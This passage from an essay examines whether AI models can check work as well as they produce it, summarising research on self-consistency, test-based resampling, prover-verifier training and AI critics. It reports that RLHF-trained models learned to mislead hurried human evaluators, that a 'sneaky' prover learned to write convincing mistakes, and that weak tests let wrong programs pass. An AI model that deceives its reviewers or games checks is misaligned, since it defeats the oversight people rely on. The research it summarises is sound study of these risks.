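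AI tools that let contractors produce more code could therefore leave the buyer worse off. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she has 20 hours a week for reviewing and that a fifth of the pieces of work she receives are flawed. If she gets ten pieces a week, she can spend two hours on each and catch 60% of the flawed ones, so she accepts an average of 0.8 flawed pieces a week. If the contractors start sending 40 pieces, she has half an hour for each. If she then catches only 20% of the flawed ones, she accepts an average of 6.4 a week.

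Four times as many deliveries have led to eight times as many accepted flaws. She could instead keep reviewing ten pieces a week properly, but the other 30 would pile up and she would gain nothing from the contractors' extra speed.

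## Work produced or checked by language models

A buyer who receives more code than she can read could ask a language model to review it. That helps only if the model judges work well. Researchers have compared how well models judge answers with how well they produce them. The theorem on detecting hallucinations doesn't show whether a particular model judges well, because it concerns a detector that must work for every possible producer.

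### Models that reject their own answers

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model's judgments disagree with its own answers. Because a model that approves everything would never disagree with itself, for some tasks they also asked the model for deliberately wrong answers, which it should then reject. For others, the model had to choose between its own answer and an alternative, shown in random order.

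GPT-4's judgments matched its answers 76% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 95% for factual questions but only 62% for a puzzle that required changing one number in an equation to reach a new total.

A mismatch between a model's answer and its judgment of that answer doesn't show which was wrong, and a model that makes a mistake and then approves it counts as consistent. Still, when Li and colleagues retrained a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, on only the cases where its answers and judgments agreed, its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and its answers and judgments both became more accurate.

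*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on tasks from 13 datasets, such as continuing a conversation or summarising an article. In one version of each task the model wrote a response, and in the other it had to pick the right one from several candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing responses but lost to them at picking the right one.

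This evidence is weaker than it seems because it compares models with people, rather than comparing how well a model judges with how well it produces. A model could be better at picking than at writing and still fit the pattern, if people were even better at picking. Similarly, in the same researchers' image experiments, the models that judged pictures were less accurate than people but more accurate than the model that produced the pictures.

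A model can also approve the answer it is most likely to give while its judgments of the other candidates make little sense. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares two scores across a whole set of candidate answers. One is how likely the model is to produce the answer, and the other is how strongly it favours "yes" over "no" when asked if the answer is right. For example, the small model Gemma-2-2B was most likely to complete "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit", but it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

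If producing and judging drew on the same knowledge in the same way, the two scores would rise and fall together. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the correlation for Gemma-2-2B was 0.76 on categories like this one and 0.58 on finding synonyms. Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to put their "yes" scores in the same order as their production scores, which raised the correlation by an average of 0.32 across the models and tasks they tested.

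However, the training did not always make the model more accurate. On the synonym task, Gemma-2-2B's score for ranking correct words highly when producing them fell from 17.9 to 0.02. On the category task, its judgments became slightly less accurate. A model's consistency with itself is therefore not enough reason to choose it as a reviewer.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Researchers have used the term "generation-verification gap" for several different things. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three in *The Future of Facts*. A model has a factual gap if it can recognise a fact that it can't recall. A computational gap exists when finding a solution takes more work than checking one, as in sudoku. A model has an aesthetic gap if it prefers writing that is better than anything it can produce.

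Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small model to compare proposed round trips through a network. A valid trip visits every point once and uses only existing connections. Given a valid trip and an invalid one, the model scored the valid trip higher 99.3% of the time on networks that weren't in its training data. When they had it generate trips itself, none were valid.

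Davidson and colleagues studied factual gaps by inventing facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight models on sentences stating these facts and tested the models after every pass. The models learned to judge a proposed cure before they could name the correct one. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to name the cure sooner than the ability to recognise it.

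After training on a new cure to replace an old one, the models named only the new cure but accepted both as correct. The training sentences included no statement that the old cure was wrong.

The researchers also asked GPT 5.4 about real basketball scores. For games from around 2013, it produced the right score 50% of the time. When it checked proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If Alice proposes the right score and Bob a wrong one, the model accepts only Alice's about 70% of the time and only Bob's about 2% of the time, assuming the two judgments are independent.

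A model that can judge a proposed score can't necessarily find the right one. Suppose a game has 1,000 plausible scores and the model judges each one with the same error rates. It will probably accept the right score, but it will also accept about 120 wrong ones.

These results fit the rule of thumb from the sudoku and sorting examples. A game has only one final score, so the producer has no choice of answers to benefit from. If the task were to state the score of any game, a model could pick a recent, widely reported one it knew well, while a checker would have to judge scores from any game. Most experiments on models fix the question in advance, which removes the advantage that the 2024 comment described. They are good evidence about whether producing or checking is easier for the same question, but they provide little evidence about a producer who can choose what to make.

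### Which wrong answers the checker sees

A model's score as a judge depends heavily on the wrong answers it has to reject. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

West and colleagues tested this by making the wrong candidates harder to spot. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the other summaries were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People remained accurate with both kinds. GPT-4 is an old model, but Davidson and colleagues found a milder version of the same weakness in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. They asked the models whether a song had held a certain place in the American charts in a certain week. The models were better at rejecting other songs from the top ten than songs that had held that place a week earlier or later.

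A contractor who tries to write a correct routine and fails will usually submit something close to correct. A buyer therefore can't rely on a reviewer's score unless the reviewer was tested on work like the work she receives.

The share of right answers also matters. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models answer 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, and then judge one another's answers without seeing the solutions. More capable models were better at both tasks, but judging improved faster than answering. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly and judged 65% of the answers correctly.

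o3's scores of 20% for answering and 65% for judging aren't comparable, because random guessing would get almost none of the answers right but about half of the judgments. If the other models answered no better than o3, a judge that rejected every answer would have scored at least 80%. Judging may still have been easier for o3 than answering, but these scores don't prove it.

Nie and colleagues then tried more elaborate checks on 500 answers. Their percentages imply that 65 of the answers were right, so rejecting everything would have scored 87%, higher than any of the checks they list. The simplest check, asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether an answer was right, accepted 445 of the 500, including 59 of the 65 right ones.

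The check whose accepted answers were most often right used two models. Each model inferred what question the answer addressed, looked for factual and logical errors, and then judged whether the answer was correct. An answer had to pass every stage with both models. The check accepted 40 answers, and 16 of them were right.

It could still save an expert time. If she read all 500 answers, roughly one in eight would be right. Reading only the 40 would raise that to one in every two or three, but she would miss 49 right answers. That makes sense if she needs only a few right answers, but not if each one is valuable.

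The researchers also used a similar check on unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Answers to 144 questions passed. People were able to check 91 of these and confirmed only ten. A common fault was citing references that don't exist.

### Asking a different model

A model may make the same mistake when it judges an answer as when it writes one. Nie and colleagues found that simple checks overrated answers from the same model and from other models by the same company. A more elaborate check with o3 largely removed this bias. They also found that a model that answers questions better doesn't always judge answers better. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3, but o3 was more accurate when both simply judged whether answers were right.

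A second model can help find errors without giving a verdict. Language models assign a probability to each token of a text, so researchers can measure how probable one model's answer is according to another. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) used this measure to look for errors in answers to multiple-choice questions. If you picked one wrong answer and one right answer at random, the second model would assign the wrong one a lower probability about 73% of the time. The first model's uncertainty about its own answers identified the wrong one only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

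On those questions, the second model didn't have to be much more capable than the first. Being different seemed to matter more, as it does with human reviewers. But on open-ended factual questions, a stronger checker helped. All the models in the study were small, so the pattern may not hold for the largest ones.

### Trying again until something passes

If a model can produce answers cheaply, a buyer can let it keep trying until a checker accepts one. Suppose 30% of its attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the checker accepts 30 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so 81% of the answers it accepts are right.

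More attempts don't change that figure. After ten attempts, there is a 99% chance that the checker has accepted something, but the accepted answer still has only an 81% chance of being right. If *a* is the share of attempts that are right and *f* is the share of wrong attempts that the checker passes, the share of accepted answers that are right is

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula.

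A weaker model might get only 5% of its attempts right. Out of 100 attempts, the same checker would then pass 5 right answers and an average of 9.5 wrong ones, so only 34% of accepted answers would be right. To get back to 81%, the checker would have to pass only about 1.2% of the wrong attempts instead of 10%.

When tasks vary in difficulty, more attempts can make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose a model gets 30% of its attempts right on half of the tasks and 5% on the other half. If it tries each task once, 68% of the accepted answers are right, because most of them come from the easier tasks. If it keeps trying until every task has an accepted answer, the share falls to 58%, because the extra attempts mostly add answers to the harder tasks, where most accepted answers are wrong.

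*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this limit in real programs. Models wrote programs for two collections of short programming tasks, with at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. The tasks' original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed which accepted programs were correct.

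Programs written by weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and then fail the hidden ones. As a result, some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. The wrong programs that passed the original tests were also less readable and followed style instructions less closely.

Stroebl and colleagues then assumed that each accepted program gained the user 1 if correct and lost up to 8 if wrong. Even if attempts were free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero, so it was better not to use them. In the earlier example, using a model that is right 30% of the time is worthwhile only if the loss from accepting a wrong answer is less than about 4.3 times the gain from accepting a right one. If the model is right 5% of the time, that limit falls to about half the gain.

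The pattern matters more than the exact numbers, because these were older models and much of the effect came from tasks with especially poor tests. Better tests raise the limit, although the audits of SWE-bench found that good tests are hard to write. The limit disappears if the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If someone has stated a theorem correctly in Lean, a model can try a million proofs, and the user can rely on the first one Lean accepts.

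### Training a model on people's approval

Developers can train a language model by rewarding it when its work passes a check, so that it produces more work of the kind that passes. If the check accepts some wrong answers, training can make those more common too. The checker then has to handle arbitrary input from a model trained to produce whatever the check accepts.

Developers often use human approval to check a model's work during training. People rate some of the model's answers, and the developers use those ratings to build an automatic score. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of training with human evaluators who had three to ten minutes to judge each answer or program. After the model was trained, the evaluators approved its work more often, although it was hardly ever more correct than before. They also became more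 likely to accept wrong work.

Nobody intended these models to be misleading. The experiment is evidence against the argument that a producer who only wants approval will usually do good work, at least when reviewers are in a hurry. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the result doesn't show how often experts with a whole day for each answer would make the same mistakes with current models.

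### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train a model to make its work easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an OpenAI experiment that tried this with school arithmetic problems. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct.

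In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the prover in two roles. They rewarded the prover for correct solutions in the "helpful" role and wrong ones in the "sneaky" role, as long as the verifier scored them highly. The sneaky solutions gave the verifier harder mistakes to train on in the next round.

The researchers wanted a helpful prover whose correct solutions the verifier would always accept, and a verifier that would reject every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. Neither model can be perfect in practice, so they looked for fewer false rejections and fewer false acceptances.

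As training continued, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although the researchers had trained the prover to convince a smaller model rather than a person. By contrast, training the prover only to get the right answer made its solutions hard for people to follow.

The helpful prover's solutions were clearer, but it solved fewer problems than a prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Producers accepted a similar loss under Native Client. A buyer may gladly accept it too if she would otherwise have to reject work she can't follow.

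The training also made people worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so in one of its roles the model learned to write more convincing mistakes. The researchers could tell right solutions from wrong ones only because they already had the correct answers. It is less clear how to run the training on work where nobody has them.

### Critics that help people review

A model that points out possible mistakes can also help a human reviewer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to write comments on problems in code. When the code contained mistakes that a language model had made naturally, people preferred the models' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

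The critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Most of that data came from tasks that didn't involve code, so the critics were useful outside the area they were trained on.

But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead reviewers or waste their time, as the worthless reports did at curl. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones. The people therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms, which is the division of labour the commenter with the sand pile hoped for.

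*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) tested how well two models could judge whether 492 pieces of AI-written code were correct. GPT-4o was right 68.5% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%. Newer models probably do better.

### Where AI improves fastest

Training by reward works best when developers have a cheap and reliable check. From this, Wei derives a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

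1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes only seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by quality, as well as separating good from bad.

Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. One of its tasks was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. A computer can quickly measure the outer hexagon and confirm that the eleven fit inside it. As with the round trip through Sweden, this doesn't prove that nothing smaller exists, but AlphaEvolve only has to compare each attempt with the last.

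People can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or a thorough set of tests for a programming exercise. But if the accountant's tests include only ordinary file names, an AI system could learn to pass them all without fixing the flaw in the upload routine.

Wei supports the law by pointing out that AI systems have solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. But Wei also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Wei's stronger prediction, that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, is hard to test because an unsolved task might be impossible or might just need more time.

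The argument is still persuasive about the direction of progress, because a model can learn more from thousands of quick, accurate scores than from a few slow, doubtful ones. If it is right, AI systems will improve fastest at work that buyers can already check easily, and more slowly at work where buyers most need help judging the result.

### AI research judged by people who know the question

Research is slow to check, and experts often disagree about its quality. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Acceptance by such a committee is therefore weak evidence that an AI-written paper is good, particularly if its producers submitted many papers and reported only the successes.

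In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each question to an AI agent, a model that can use tools and work for long periods without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge approaches that an ordinary reviewer might not understand.

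One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles what a model has seen. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional money for computing. They handled all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments.

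The original authors rejected both papers, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the writing hard to follow and the experiments poorly chosen. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signals exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

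The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own but gave up on the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Each agent could also ask a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, to review its drafts. Over fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the faults the authors later raised, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making narrower claims, and didn't redesign the research.

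The agents tried to avoid mistakes by claiming less, like the generator that outputs only "I am a language model". The authors still thought that some of the agents' remaining conclusions went beyond the evidence. Choosing an easier claim helps only if the recipient would be satisfied with it, and conference organizers want papers that are both correct and important.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew an AI system had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same problems. They plan to test more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

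The authors see signs that the AI reviewer was better at judging research than the agents were at doing it. But since they rejected both papers, a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. A fairer test would also include good papers, such as those by the original authors.
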